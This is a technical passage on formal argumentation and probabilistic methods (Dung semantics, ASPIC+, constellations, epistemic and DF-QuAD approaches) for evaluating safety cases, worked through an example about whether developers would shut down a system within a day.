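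| Preferred | {a, c} | {a, c} and {b, d} |
| Stable | {a, c} | {a, c} and {b, d} |

Once d is added, every argument has an attacker, so the empty set defends nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The preferred and stable extensions give two consistent positions, one for the developer and one for the critic.

Carbogim and colleagues distinguish credulous systems, which accept a conclusion if at least one alternative position supports it, from sceptical systems, which accept it only if all of them do. A credulous developer could pick {a, c} and report that Removal stands. For a decision about safety, the grounded extension is better because it leaves the matter open until someone tries the login again.

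Stable and preferred extensions can also differ. The simplest case is a single argument that attacks itself, such as an unsigned comment saying that nobody should trust unsigned comments. Its graph has one preferred extension, the empty set, and no stable extension. Dung argues that even a correctly drawn graph can lack a stable extension, because the situation it represents may have no stable solution. One of his examples is a love triangle in which A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A.

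### Adding support and structure

A safety case consists mostly of support, which an attack graph cannot record. Let p be the argument for the parent claim, that the system is offline within seven days. This claim depends on Removal. If the author draws only the attack from b to a, and there is no reply c, the grounded extension is {b, p}, so p is accepted even though a, the argument for Removal, is defeated.

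The author could fix this by drawing another arrow from b to p and one from b to every argument above p. In a case with hundreds of claims, somebody would eventually miss an arrow.

#### Bipolar frameworks

A bipolar framework adds a second relation, for support. The author then needs a rule for what happens to a claim that loses some of its support. In *Argumentation-based Semantics for Attack-Defense Networks*, Gabbay, Horne and colleagues say that an attacker has to defeat all of a claim's supports if they are independent, but only one if they work only jointly. Detection, revision, removal and the side-claim support the seven-day claim jointly, so b is enough to defeat it. Experts have to notice this difference themselves when they read a GSN diagram, whereas a bipolar framework with joint support requires the author to record it.

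Gabbay and colleagues also point out that defeating every known support for a claim does not show that the claim is false, since someone may find new support. Assurance 2.0 marks such a claim as unsupported for much the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that people see support between statements in a debate where a plain attack graph has none. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) showed laypeople two dialogues in five stages and asked how far they agreed with each statement and how the statements were related. Participants saw positive relations that the notion of defence could not always account for, and they interpreted some statements and relations differently from how the researchers intended. Polberg and Hunter describe the results as indicative, and safety engineers might be more consistent than laypeople. If not, two reviewers could draw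 different graphs from the same safety case and compute different extensions, even if both calculated correctly.

#### Structured argumentation

In structured argumentation, the author writes down what the arguments contain, and a program can work out the attacks. In ASPIC+, for example, the framework to which Prakken gives most attention, the author supplies premises and two kinds of inference rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, while a defeasible rule only makes the conclusion reasonable in the absence of objections. An argument is a tree of premises and rules. Another argument can attack an uncertain premise (undermining), the conclusion of a defeasible rule (rebutting), or the use of a defeasible rule (undercutting). An attack on any part of a tree also counts against every larger tree containing it. The result is an ordinary attack graph, whose extensions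 can be computed as before.

For Removal, the author would write a defeasible rule: if staff took the system offline within a day in a drill, they will do so in an emergency. The defeater b undercuts this rule on the grounds that the rule does not hold under commercial pressure. The seven-day claim follows by a strict rule from detection, revision, removal and the side-claim. Since p contains a, b's attack on p now follows automatically.

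Assurance 2.0 fits this scheme less neatly. It aims to make every reasoning step deductive, which in ASPIC+ would make each step a strict rule, and strict rules cannot be undercut. The worry about commercial pressure would therefore have to attack the side-claim that the drill represents real conditions. In Assurance 2.0 itself, though, reviewers can attach a defeater to any step if they find its written justification unconvincing.

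Writing out the contents of the arguments also exposes a mistake in the three-argument graph. An outside off switch doesn't refute the worry that staff will hesitate, so the graph should not have c attacking b. Because it does, the extension {a, c} commits anyone who replies with c to the claim that the *developer* takes the system offline within a day.

The reply works better as a new argument that *somebody* takes the system offline within a day. Together with detection, revision and the side-claim, it gives a second argument for the seven-day claim, one that doesn't contain argument a. The grounded extension then includes b, c and this second argument, but not a. This matches the changes developers would make under Assurance 2.0. Reinstatement gave the wrong answer because the graph had an arrow from c to b that the contents of the arguments do not justify, and the abstract calculation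 could not reveal this.

Even a correctly generated graph loses information about where a fault lies. The arrows from b to a and from b to p look the same, although the fault is in a and affects p only because p contains a. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) keeps direct attacks separate from the relation between an argument and its parts. The paper is about argumentation in general, not safety cases, but the distinction would help a reviewer decide which step to repair.

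### An open defeater under each method

Suppose a reviewer has just attached objection b to a and nobody has investigated it. In an attack graph, nothing attacks b, so b belongs to the grounded extension and has the same standing as a proven objection, even if it is only a hunch. In Assurance 2.0, b stays open and the claim becomes unsupported. The practical difference is small at this stage, because neither method lets the developer rely on Removal.

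The difference matters more when someone replies. Suppose a colleague of the developer adds a note, c, saying only "I don't think this is a real problem". Both methods allow doubts about doubts, but they treat this one very differently:

| Situation | Attack graph, grounded extension | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| b is open and has no reply | b accepted, a rejected | b open, a unsupported |
| c is an uninvestigated reply to b | c accepted, b rejected, a accepted | b and c open, a unsupported |
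| Developers have shown that b is false | a accepted | a supported again |

In the attack graph, the note is enough to restore the argument for Removal. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules for Assurance 2.0, a doubt about b cannot make b false; only counter-evidence, or an exact defeater that developers have shown to be true, can do that. The second row of the table is a strong reason not to use a plain attack graph for a safety case.

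#### Does a third label help?

Many researchers describe the result of an attack graph by giving each argument one of three labels, instead of listing a set of accepted arguments. In the version that Polberg and Hunter use, an argument is "in" if all its attackers are out, "out" if at least one attacker is in, and "undecided" otherwise. "Undecided" seems like the right label for an open defeater.

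Under these rules, however, b cannot be undecided. It has no attackers, so all its attackers are trivially out, and b must be in. In a finite graph, an "undecided" label arises only from a cycle, such as the dispute between c and d about access. The label means that the arguments are deadlocked, whereas an open defeater in Assurance 2.0 is one that people have not finished investigating.

The author can force the label "undecided" by making each open defeater attack itself. The defeater b then becomes undecided, and so does a, which b attacks. If an uninvestigated reply c also attacks itself, all three are undecided. Once the developers have checked c and found it sound, the author deletes c's attack on itself. Then c is in, b is out and a is in, as Assurance 2.0 requires.

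But the worry about commercial pressure does not really contradict itself. The self-attack only marks it as "not yet investigated", and someone has to add and remove the self-attack by hand. The undecided label can therefore show that a worry has not been investigated, but it would be clearer to record the state of the investigation separately.

### Burden of proof

The two methods treat open defeaters differently because they place the burden of proof differently. Dung showed that a short logic program can evaluate an attack graph. As Carbogim and colleagues present it, the program has two rules, which in words are:

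- An argument is acceptable if nobody can show that it is defeated.
- An argument is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it.

In a Dung attack graph, an argument that nobody attacks is accepted, even if it has no evidence behind it. The same rule applies to defeaters, so the developer has to answer b, then the reviewer has to answer c, and the first side to leave an attack unanswered loses.

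In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a claim with nothing beneath it starts out unsupported unless the author has marked it as an assumption and justified it. Once a reviewer attaches a defeater, the developers have to deal with it.

Bloomfield and colleagues make this explicit by translating safety cases into answer-set programming, a type of logic programming that distinguishes between "proved false" and "not proved". Clarissa can export a case to a program called s(CASP), which then analyses it. For Removal, with the defeater attached directly to the claim, the translated rule would look like this:

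`removal :- drill, representative, -pressure`

Under the rule, Removal follows if the drill succeeded, the drill was representative, and the worry about pressure is *proved false*. The minus sign stands for that last condition, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. Replacing it with "not", meaning "not proved", would shift the burden to the reviewer, because Removal would stand until a reviewer proved that the pressure was a real problem.

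It makes sense to put the burden on developers, because wrongly approving a dangerous system is usually worse than delaying a safe one. But a reviewer can then hold up a deployment with a note that took a minute to write. An attack graph hardly helps, because it lets the developer defeat that note with an equally careless reply. It would be better to require the reviewer to say what is wrong and why it matters, as a Defeater Card does.

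### Attempts to apply formal argumentation to safety cases

Researchers have been trying to combine formal argumentation with safety cases since at least 1999. They have produced worked examples, catalogues and prototype software, but have done very little testing. None of the projects described here measured whether formal argumentation helps reviewers find more flaws or make better decisions.

*Extending the Abstract Argumentation Framework to Include Argument Dynamics* (Carbogim, Robertson and Lee, 1999) applies an extended framework to an example from a standard safety engineering text. *Dynamics in Formal Argumentation* (Carbogim, 2000) works through a textbook example in detail. A pump fills a pressure tank, and a relay has to open to stop the pump before the tank bursts. One set of logical rules describes how the system should work and yields an argument that the tank is operating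 properly. A separate set represents a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could lead to an accident.

The program works backwards from the accident. The tank ruptures if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds, which can happen if the relay's contacts fail to open. The program then adds a matching rule to the system description, that the relay is closed when it should be open. From this it derives that the tank is not operating properly, which attacks the original argument. Engineers can therefore generate defeaters from a hazard analysis they already have, but only for faults in the fault tree.

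Carbogim found that the existing framework had no good way to express one natural reply, that the failure would matter much less if the system had an extra relay. Like the outside off switch in the shutdown example, this reply proposes changing the system, whereas an attack graph only evaluates a fixed set of arguments. Carbogim therefore added rules for revising the argument after an attack. The thesis also applies such rules to a debate about cancer risk and to contract negotiation between software agents, but the tank is its only example from safety engineering.

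#### Argument schemes and dialogue games

Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, took a less mathematical approach and wrote critical questions for ten common forms of safety argument. For tests under operating conditions, one question is how accurately the test reflects real use. Asking this about the shutdown drill would probably raise the worry about commercial pressure.

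Their most striking example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, when a mid-air fire killed all fourteen people on board. The aircraft's safety case had classed fuel leaks as "Improbable" on the basis of past data. The critical questions for an argument from past data include whether the source is credible, whether other sources agree, and whether anything has changed since. Engineers had modified the Nimrod for in-flight refuelling, and maintenance staff thought leaks were much more common than the data suggested.

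Yuan and Kelly believe that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. But they illustrated the questions with criticisms that an official inquiry had already published. The example shows that people can use the questions to organise known objections, but not whether a reviewer in 2005 would have found the problem by asking them.

Yuan and Kelly also proposed dialogue games for safety reviews, which *Computer-assisted safety argument review* develops into working software. A dialogue game is a set of rules about who may say what, and when. The proposer builds a GSN argument. The reviewer can then present a counter-argument, ask why a claim is true, request information, or demand that the proposer resolve an inconsistency. Before ending a turn, the proposer must respond to each of these moves, if necessary by withdrawing a claim. The proposer therefore bears a burden of proof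 close to that in Assurance 2.0. The game continues until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument or the proposer withdraws it, and it doesn't compute an extension.

Two safety engineers and two experts in human-computer interaction evaluated the third version of the software. The engineers completed their tasks without difficulty, and the experts gave the software an average usability score of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. These results suggest that people can learn to use it. To find out whether it improves reviews, researchers could give two groups the same flawed safety case, let only one group use the software, and count the flaws each group finds.

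#### Attack–defence trees

Security engineers use attack–defence trees to plan how to protect something, with each layer showing ways to overcome the layer above. These trees look like attack graphs, but Gabbay and colleagues found important differences when they tried to read a tree as a bipolar framework. An accepted argument in an attack graph always defeats its target, whereas a security attack may fail or only weaken its target. For example, an intruder might bribe a guard instead of killing him. Countermeasures also cost money and can have side effects.

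These differences matter for safety cases too, because many safety measures make a failure less likely without ruling it out. Commercial pressure might delay the shutdown by an hour or a week, and an attack from b to a represents both the same way. Gabbay and colleagues propose extending the formalism to cover such cases and illustrate their proposal with small examples.

#### Assumptions outside the formal argument

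More expressive formalisms may not remove the main obstacle. Robertson, in *Can Formal Argumentation Raise our Confidence in Safe Design?*, a 1999 talk based on a prototype from a safety-related field, warned that formal argumentation systems depend on many assumptions that are not purely technical, whichever formal representation engineers choose. Carbogim and colleagues explain that nobody can put an entire safety argument inside the formal system, so people have to manage how the formal system fits with everything outside it. In the shutdown example, a program can work out what follows if the outside party has access to the off switch, but someone still has to check that they do by ringing them and asking them to log in.

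## What do the probabilities in probabilistic argumentation mean?

A phone call can settle whether the outside party can log in, but many other doubts are harder to resolve. An assessor might think it 60% likely that commercial pressure is a real problem, and a Dung attack graph can't represent that figure. Researchers have added numbers between 0 and 1 to attack graphs in three main ways. In the constellations approach, the number is the probability that an argument belongs in the graph. In the epistemic approach, it is a degree of belief in the argument. In gradual semantics, it is the argument's strength, which may or may not be a probability. Fan (2022), in *Probabilistic Deduction*, credits the distinction between constellations and epistemic approaches to Anthony Hunter.

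To compare the three, we need a graph in which every attack is justified. An outside off switch doesn't refute the worry about staff, so c is now a reply that does:

- a: Staff took the system offline within a day in a drill, so they will do so in an emergency.
- b: A shutdown would put a large contract at risk, so staff may hesitate in an emergency.
- c: In an unannounced drill, which staff took for a real emergency, they met the deadline despite the cost, so money doesn't make them hesitate.

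As before, b attacks a and c attacks b. Suppose the assessor assigns 1 to a, 0.6 to b and 0.5 to c. These values are invented.

### Constellations: the probability that an argument is present

Li, Oren and Norman (2011), in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, give each argument and each attack a probability of being present. A graph with uncertain parts then stands for many possible graphs, some with b in them and some without. Li and colleagues assume that the arguments are present or absent independently of one another. If all the attacks are certain, the probability of a particular graph G is

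P(G) = (product of P(x) for each argument x in G) × (product of 1 − P(y) for each argument y left out).

Uncertain attacks add similar factors, but only where both of the arguments they connect are present. The probability that a survives is the sum of P(G) over all the graphs whose grounded extension (the arguments that Dung's most cautious rule accepts) contains a. The shutdown example has four possible graphs:

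| Arguments present | Probability | Grounded extension | Does a survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | {a} | Yes |
| a, c | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | {a, c} | Yes |
| a, b | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | {b} | No |
| a, b, c | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | {a, c} | Yes |

The probabilities of the three graphs in which a survives add up to 0.70. It is quicker to note that a fails only if b is present and c is absent, which gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

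The meaning of "present" is less obvious. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a debate in which one participant has an argument and thinks there is a 30% chance that the others know of a counterargument, so the argument survives with probability 0.7. The 30% is the chance that somebody *knows* the counterargument, not that it is correct. If a developer used the numbers this way, 0.70 would be the probability of winning the argument with the reviewers.

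For a safety case, it makes more sense to call an argument present if its premises are true. On this reading, 0.6 is the probability that a shutdown would endanger a large contract, and 0.5 is the probability that staff mistook the unannounced drill for an emergency. Both can be true, in which case c defeats b. The numbers can't be the probabilities of the *conclusions*, that staff may hesitate and that they won't, because those contradict each other and the last row of the table would give a probability of 0.30 to something impossible.

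Even on this reading, 0.70 is the probability that the argument from the drill survives the listed objections, not the probability that the developer takes the system offline within a day. The staff may still act in time if the argument fails, and something that nobody listed may stop them even if the argument survives.

Gabbay and colleagues noticed that some attacks in attack–defence trees only weaken their target. Attack probabilities can partly deal with this problem. Suppose that b, even if present and unanswered, has only a 50% chance of delaying the shutdown past the deadline. The assessor can assign a probability of 0.5 to the attack from b to a, and a then survives with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85.

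### Epistemic: the degree of belief in an argument

Thimm (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, leaves the graph fixed and uses probability to represent belief. An assessor spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible sets of accepted arguments, and the probability of an argument a, P(a), is the total assigned to the sets that contain a. Polberg and Hunter count an argument as believed if its probability is above 0.5 and disbelieved if it is below 0.5.

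The attacks don't determine these beliefs, but they can limit them. Researchers have proposed many such limits, and the main ones for an attack from b to a are:

| Constraint | Rule | Effect on the shutdown example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | If P(b) > 0.5, then P(a) ≤ 0.5 | Someone who believes b can't also believe a |
| Coherent | P(a) ≤ 1 − P(b) | A belief of 0.6 in b caps a at 0.40 |
| Semi-optimistic | P(a) ≥ 1 − (sum of P for all attackers of a) | A belief of 0.6 in b means a is at least 0.40 |
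| Founded | An argument with no attackers has probability 1 | c must be 1 |

The invented values break some of these rules. Coherence caps a at 0.40, but the assessor gave it 1. Coherence also applies to the attack from c to b, so a belief of 0.5 in c caps b at 0.5, but the assessor gave b 0.6. To keep b at 0.6, the assessor would have to lower c to 0.40 or less.

Thimm requires coherence and both lower bounds in the table. In the shutdown example, c must then be 1, so b must be 0, and therefore a must be 1, which is again the grounded extension. The same happens in every finite graph without cycles, so partial belief requires a cycle. For example, if two arguments about the outside party's access contradict each other and nothing else bears on them, any two beliefs that add up to 1 are allowed. Thimm suggests choosing the least biased option (the one with maximum entropy), which gives 0.5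 to each, and proves that this choice always matches the grounded extension. The 0.5 reflects a lack of information and isn't an estimate of how often such logins work.

Like plain attack graphs, the founded constraint has the problem of giving an uninvestigated note full belief merely because nobody has answered it. Polberg and Hunter treat the constraints as optional, so an assessor can drop this one. If c then stays at 0.5, coherence and the semi-optimistic rule together set both b and a to 0.5.

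#### Why one method gives 0.70 and the other at most 0.40

The two approaches use 0.6 for different things, which is why they seem to disagree about a. In the constellations calculation, 0.6 is the probability of b's premise before anyone considers the reply, c. Taking c into account reduces the probability that b survives to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In the epistemic approach, 0.6 is the assessor's belief in b after considering everything, including c. If we put the constellations result of 0.30 into the coherence rule, a can be as high as 0.70, so the two approaches no longer conflict.

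An analyst who asks an expert for probabilities has to say whether the expert should take the replies into account. Suppose the expert has already allowed for the unannounced drill and gives b a probability of 0.30. If the analyst enters this in the constellations calculation, the drill is counted a second time through c, which lowers b's probability to 0.15 and raises a's from 0.70 to 0.85.

It also matters whether the belief is in an argument or in its conclusion. Polberg and Hunter suggest that believing an argument can mean believing its premises and the conclusion drawn from them. The worry about the contract only undercuts the argument from the drill, since staff might hesitate for an hour and still meet the deadline. An assessor can therefore believe b to degree 0.6 and Removal to degree 0.7 without contradiction. Coherence limits belief in the argument from the drill to 0.40, but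 this limit doesn't apply to Removal. For a rebutting defeater, such as a copy of the model that the developer can't switch off, the limit does apply to the claim itself.

### Gradual semantics: the strength of an argument

Gradual semantics start with a base score for each argument and adjust it for attacks and supports to produce a final strength. Researchers call a graph with base scores and both kinds of relation a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016, is a widely used way to calculate the strengths. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out the steps and uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments.

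For an argument with base score τ, first combine the final strengths x₁, x₂, … of its attackers into a single attacking force:

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…

Then combine the supporters in the same way into a supporting force v⁺. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding force is 0. The final strength is

- τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)) if the attack is stronger,
- τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻) if the support is stronger,
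- τ if they are equal.

In the shutdown example, nothing attacks c, so it keeps its base score of 0.5. The strength of b is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30, and the strength of a is 1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.70.

This matches the constellations result because, when a graph contains only attacks and each argument attacks at most one other, DF-QuAD multiplies the same probabilities that the constellations approach would multiply for independent arguments. But the match depends on the formula. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes DF-QuAD alongside another method, quadratic energy, which reduces the base score of an argument under a total attack of z by the fraction z²/(1 + z²). With the same graph and base scores, this gives strengths of 0.48 for b and about 0.81 for a. The shutdown procedure hasn't changed, so 0.70 and 0.81 can't both be the probability of the same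 event.

The base score may not be a probability. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) notes that one can think of it as initial credence in an argument or as the argument's importance. These can differ, since a worry about the contract could be very important but very unlikely. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) distinguishes probabilistic frameworks, which produce the probability that an argument is accepted, from quantitative bipolar frameworks, which produce a final strength.

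#### Support in DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD has an obvious attraction for safety cases, because it includes support. But it combines supporters as if any one of them could be enough. The seven-day claim has four supports in the original example: detection at 0.48, revision at 0.81, removal at 0.56 and the side-claim at 0.80. If the seven-day claim has a base score of 0, its final strength is

1 − (0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44 × 0.20) ≈ 0.99.

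The argument needs all four to be true, so the probability that it holds can't exceed 0.48, the probability of the weakest. An engineer who drew the diagram and relied on the computed result would report near certainty for a shutdown procedure that fails at the detection stage more than half the time. One way to avoid this is to draw the *failure* of each part as an attacker, but then the diagram no longer looks much like a safety case.

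DF-QuAD also returns the base score whenever attack and support are equal. A claim with strong evidence on both sides therefore gets the same strength as a claim that nobody has investigated, although an assessor would want to treat them differently.

### One reply to two defeaters

DF-QuAD and the constellations approach can also disagree in a graph that contains only attacks. Suppose there is a further defeater:

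- b₂: Staff knew about the original drill in advance, so it doesn't show how they would react to a surprise.

The unannounced drill addresses both this defeater and the one about the contract, now called b₁. Each defeater has a probability of 0.6, and c stays at 0.5.

In the constellations approach, there are two cases. If c is present, it defeats both b₁ and b₂, and a survives. If c is absent, a survives only if both defeaters are absent too, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The total is

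0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58.

DF-QuAD calculates a strength of 0.30 for each defeater, as before. It combines the two strengths into an attacking force of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the strength of a is 0.49.

The gap arises because DF-QuAD uses c once to weaken b₁ and again to weaken b₂, then combines the two results as if they were independent. The developer ran only one unannounced drill, so both worries disappear if it was convincing and both remain if it wasn't. DF-QuAD's calculation would suit two separate drills, each with its own 50% chance of being convincing. The constellations approach handles the single drill correctly because it evaluates each possible graph as a whole, and c is either in that graph or not.

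The hidden assumption makes DF-QuAD too pessimistic in this example, but it can also make it too optimistic, which is more dangerous. In the earlier case with the single defeater b, the developer might add a second reply, an observer's report that staff met the deadline in the unannounced drill. If the report also has a value of 0.5, DF-QuAD reduces b to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 and raises a to 0.85. But both replies describe the same drill, and both would fail if staff had guessed that it was only a drill, so the correct figure for a is still 0.70. A developer could raise the score by describing the same evidence several times, much as one could pad a list of defeaters to raise a Baconian score.

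An analyst using the constellations approach also makes this mistake if they enter the two replies as independent arguments. Li and colleagues describe independence as a "critical simplifying assumption", and even the figure of 0.58 depends on it. If b₁ and b₂ each keep their probability of 0.6 but are always present or absent together, a survives with probability 0.70. If at least one of them is always present, that probability falls to 0.50.

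#### Modelling the dependence

To avoid assuming independence, an analyst can specify a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the arguments. *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) does this by translating the graph into a logic program with probabilities attached to some of its facts. Several arguments can depend on the same fact, so the drill would appear only once, however many replies relied on it. The program can also compute, for example, how belief in one argument would change if another turned out to be acceptable. In the two-defeater example, a would rise from 0.58 to 1 if c proved to be present and drop to 0.16 if c proved to be absent, so it would be well worth the developer asking the staff whether they had guessed.

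Fan starts from rules with conditional probabilities and works out a joint distribution that fits them, if one exists. This can expose inconsistent estimates. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that the drill was representative, a 90% chance that staff will meet the deadline if it was, and an 80% chance overall that they will meet it. The first two estimates imply that the overall chance is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Fan uses the same figures in an abstract example, where fitting all three would require a probability of −0.01. An assessor could easily miss such an inconsistency in a case with hundreds of claims.

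### The cost of exact calculation

The obvious way to calculate a constellations probability is to list all the possible graphs, as in the table above. Even if every attack is certain, n uncertain arguments give 2ⁿ graphs, so 50 uncertain arguments give about a million billion.

Li and colleagues avoid this by sampling. A program builds a graph at random, including each argument with its stated probability, and checks whether a survives. After many repetitions, the share of graphs in which a survives approximates the answer. For an error of at most ε with roughly 95% confidence, they estimate that the number of samples N must satisfy

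N > 4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4,

where p is the observed share, slightly adjusted. If p is about 0.70, getting within one percentage point takes around 8,400 samples, however many arguments there are. This is quick on a modern computer. Small probabilities need more work, because an error of one percentage point is useless for a risk of 1 in 1,000. Estimating that risk to within 1 in 10,000 takes around 400,000 samples.

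Popescu and Wallner (2024) prove in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* that calculating the exact number of possible graphs in which an argument is accepted is very hard (#P-complete), even if the graph has no cycles. This is surprising because finding the accepted arguments in a *single* graph without cycles is easy.

Their algorithm is designed for graphs that are nearly trees. It breaks the graph into small overlapping groups of arguments, solves each group, and combines the results. The groups are larger when the graph has a higher tree-width, which means it is further from being a tree. Popescu and Wallner tested the algorithm on artificial grids of arguments, allowing five minutes for each. It solved every grid up to five arguments wide, including some with 750 arguments, but ran out of time on 8 of the 28 grids that were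 six wide and 10 of the 28 that were seven wide. The algorithm calculates the probability that a chosen *set* of arguments is an extension, which is not quite the same as the probability that a single argument survives.

These results are fairly encouraging for safety cases, which people usually draw as trees with a few cross-links for shared evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the tree-width of real ones, though. Popescu and Wallner also found that, in four tests, a version of their program that used rounded decimals returned a probability of 0 when the true answer was small but positive. That error would matter to safety engineers. A version that used exact fractions avoided it and was only slightly slower on most of the grids.

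Gradual semantics require much less computation than the constellations approach. If the graph has no cycles, a program can start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and calculate each argument's strength once. This makes gradual semantics convenient for large or frequently changing graphs, but they are faster because they ignore the dependence that makes the constellations calculation slow.

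### How people judge arguments

Polberg and Hunter also used their experiment with laypeople to test Dung's semantics and the epistemic constraints. They recruited participants online and kept only those who passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. This left 80 of the 156 entries, 40 for each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. The 80 entries came from 69 people.

In one dialogue, a speaker says that hospital staff don't need flu shots (A), and a second speaker replies that shots would be good for them because they are often exposed to the virus (B). The first speaker then argues that a mask is enough (C), and the second replies that the virus also spreads by touch (D). The first speaker says the vaccine causes flu (E), and the second denies it (F). After each of the five steps in the dialogue, participants rated every statement on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons.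 Polberg and Hunter converted the ratings into probabilities, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" in increments of one sixth.

Under Dung's semantics, B should be accepted at the start, rejected when C attacks it, accepted again when D attacks C, rejected when E is added, and accepted again when F attacks E. Instead, 36 of the 40 participants agreed with B at every step, and the other four disagreed with it at every step. Three quarters of the participants disagreed with A throughout.

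This doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly. Many used their own knowledge, and some didn't reveal it, so they may have rejected the argument about masks before anyone answered it. They also disagreed about how the arguments were related. At the first step, 18 participants took B as a reason against A and 18 took it as a reason for A, which Polberg and Hunter attribute to initial confusion about the task. No more than half of the participants identified all the attacks the researchers intended at any step of this dialogue, and only 30% did at the last step. The constellations approach can represent this kind of disagreement by giving each version of the argument graph a probability.

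Polberg and Hunter also found that the three labels used with attack graphs were too few, because most participants used at least four levels of agreement during a dialogue.

Participants obeyed some epistemic constraints more than others. They mostly obeyed the rational constraint, which forbids believing both an argument and its attacker. Polberg and Hunter compare this result with an earlier study in which people avoided such conflicts 78% of the time. Participants more often violated coherence, which requires that belief in an argument and belief in its attacker add up to no more than 1. For example, someone who agrees with an attacker (5/6) and somewhat disagrees with its target (2/6) is rational but not coherent. In the dialogue about hospital staff, participants satisfied the semi-optimistic lower bound up to twice as often as coherence. They rarely satisfied the full set of conditions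 that Thimm requires. Polberg and Hunter conclude that people can believe arguments more strongly than some of the constraints allow.

An earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, which Polberg and Hunter discuss, used simpler dialogues in which personal knowledge mattered less. In one, a driver brakes and the car slows down, then someone says the brake fluid was empty, and someone else says the car had just been serviced. Belief in the original argument fell after the attack and recovered only partly after the reply. Dung's semantics predict a full recovery, while the constellations approach and DF-QuAD both allow a partial one. In the shutdown example, a falls from 1 to 0.40 when b attacks it and recovers to 0.70 when c attacks b.

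If safety engineers judge arguments in a similar way, reviewers who are asked how far they agree with each claim and defeater will probably give some answers that can't all be probabilities. Forcing the answers to satisfy coherence would make them consistent but not necessarily accurate.

### Comparing the four methods

Someone can check a probability against outcomes only if they can find out whether the event happened. Dung's semantics don't produce a probability. The constellations approach gives the probability that an argument survives its listed attackers, so an investigator would have to establish which premises were true. In the epistemic approach, someone could check a belief in Removal against what happens in a real emergency, but checking a belief in the argument from the drill would again need an investigation.

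The formalism alone doesn't specify what the event is. In *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation*, Riveret, Baroni and colleagues (2017) combine the constellations and epistemic approaches in one framework, but deliberately leave open whether the probabilities are frequencies or degrees of belief. They also add a form of support, suited to safety cases, in which an argument can be present only if all its parts are present, and believed only if all its parts are believed.

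| | Dung | Constellations | Epistemic | Gradual (DF-QuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Arguments and attacks | The same, each with a probability of being present | A fixed graph, some beliefs and a choice of constraints | Arguments, attacks, supports and base scores |
| Output | Sets of arguments that can be accepted together | Probability that an argument or set is accepted | Beliefs, or limits on them | A strength for each argument |
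| Support | None in the basic version | None in the basic version; Riveret and colleagues add parts of arguments | None in the basic version; Riveret and colleagues add parts of arguments | Built in, but treats each support as enough by itself |
| Dependence | No probabilities, so the question doesn't arise | Handles a shared argument correctly, but usually assumes that arguments are present independently | Allows any dependence, but the constraints don't determine it | Ignores it |
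| Could the output be scored against outcomes? | No | Yes, if people can check which arguments were really present | Yes, if the belief is in something people can check | Only in special cases where the strength equals a probability |

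## How is probability carried from the evidence up to the top claim?

Probabilistic argumentation starts with probabilities already attached to the arguments. In a safety case, engineers have to derive those numbers from evidence, such as a shutdown drill, then combine them step by step into a figure for the top claim. Most methods use only simple arithmetic, but choosing the right formula is hard because the same three confidence figures can give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which one is used.

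### How much did the evidence contribute?

P(C | E) can be high even if the evidence did almost nothing, so assessors also need confirmation measures, such as the difference P(C | E) − P(C). Other measures use ratios. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, discuss one due to Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Another is due to I. J. Good, and goes back to codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War:

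Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Both are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Good's measure is also the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim, where the odds are P(C) / (1 − P(C)). Here are some values, using logarithms to base 10:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
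| 90% | 91% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The last row describes a medical test that never misses a particular disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive probably doesn't have it, even though the test result is strong evidence. The second row describes the opposite case, where confidence is high but the evidence is weak.

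Keynes's measure ranks a rise in confidence from 50% to 90% above a rise from 90% to 99%, while Good's measure ranks them the other way round. Keynes's measure can never be large for a claim that was already likely, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Good's measure reflects the cut in doubt from 10% to 1%, which makes it more useful for safety claims that start out likely. It also requires assessors to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the various measures to agree when evidence is strong, and see value in using several because each requires a different judgement.

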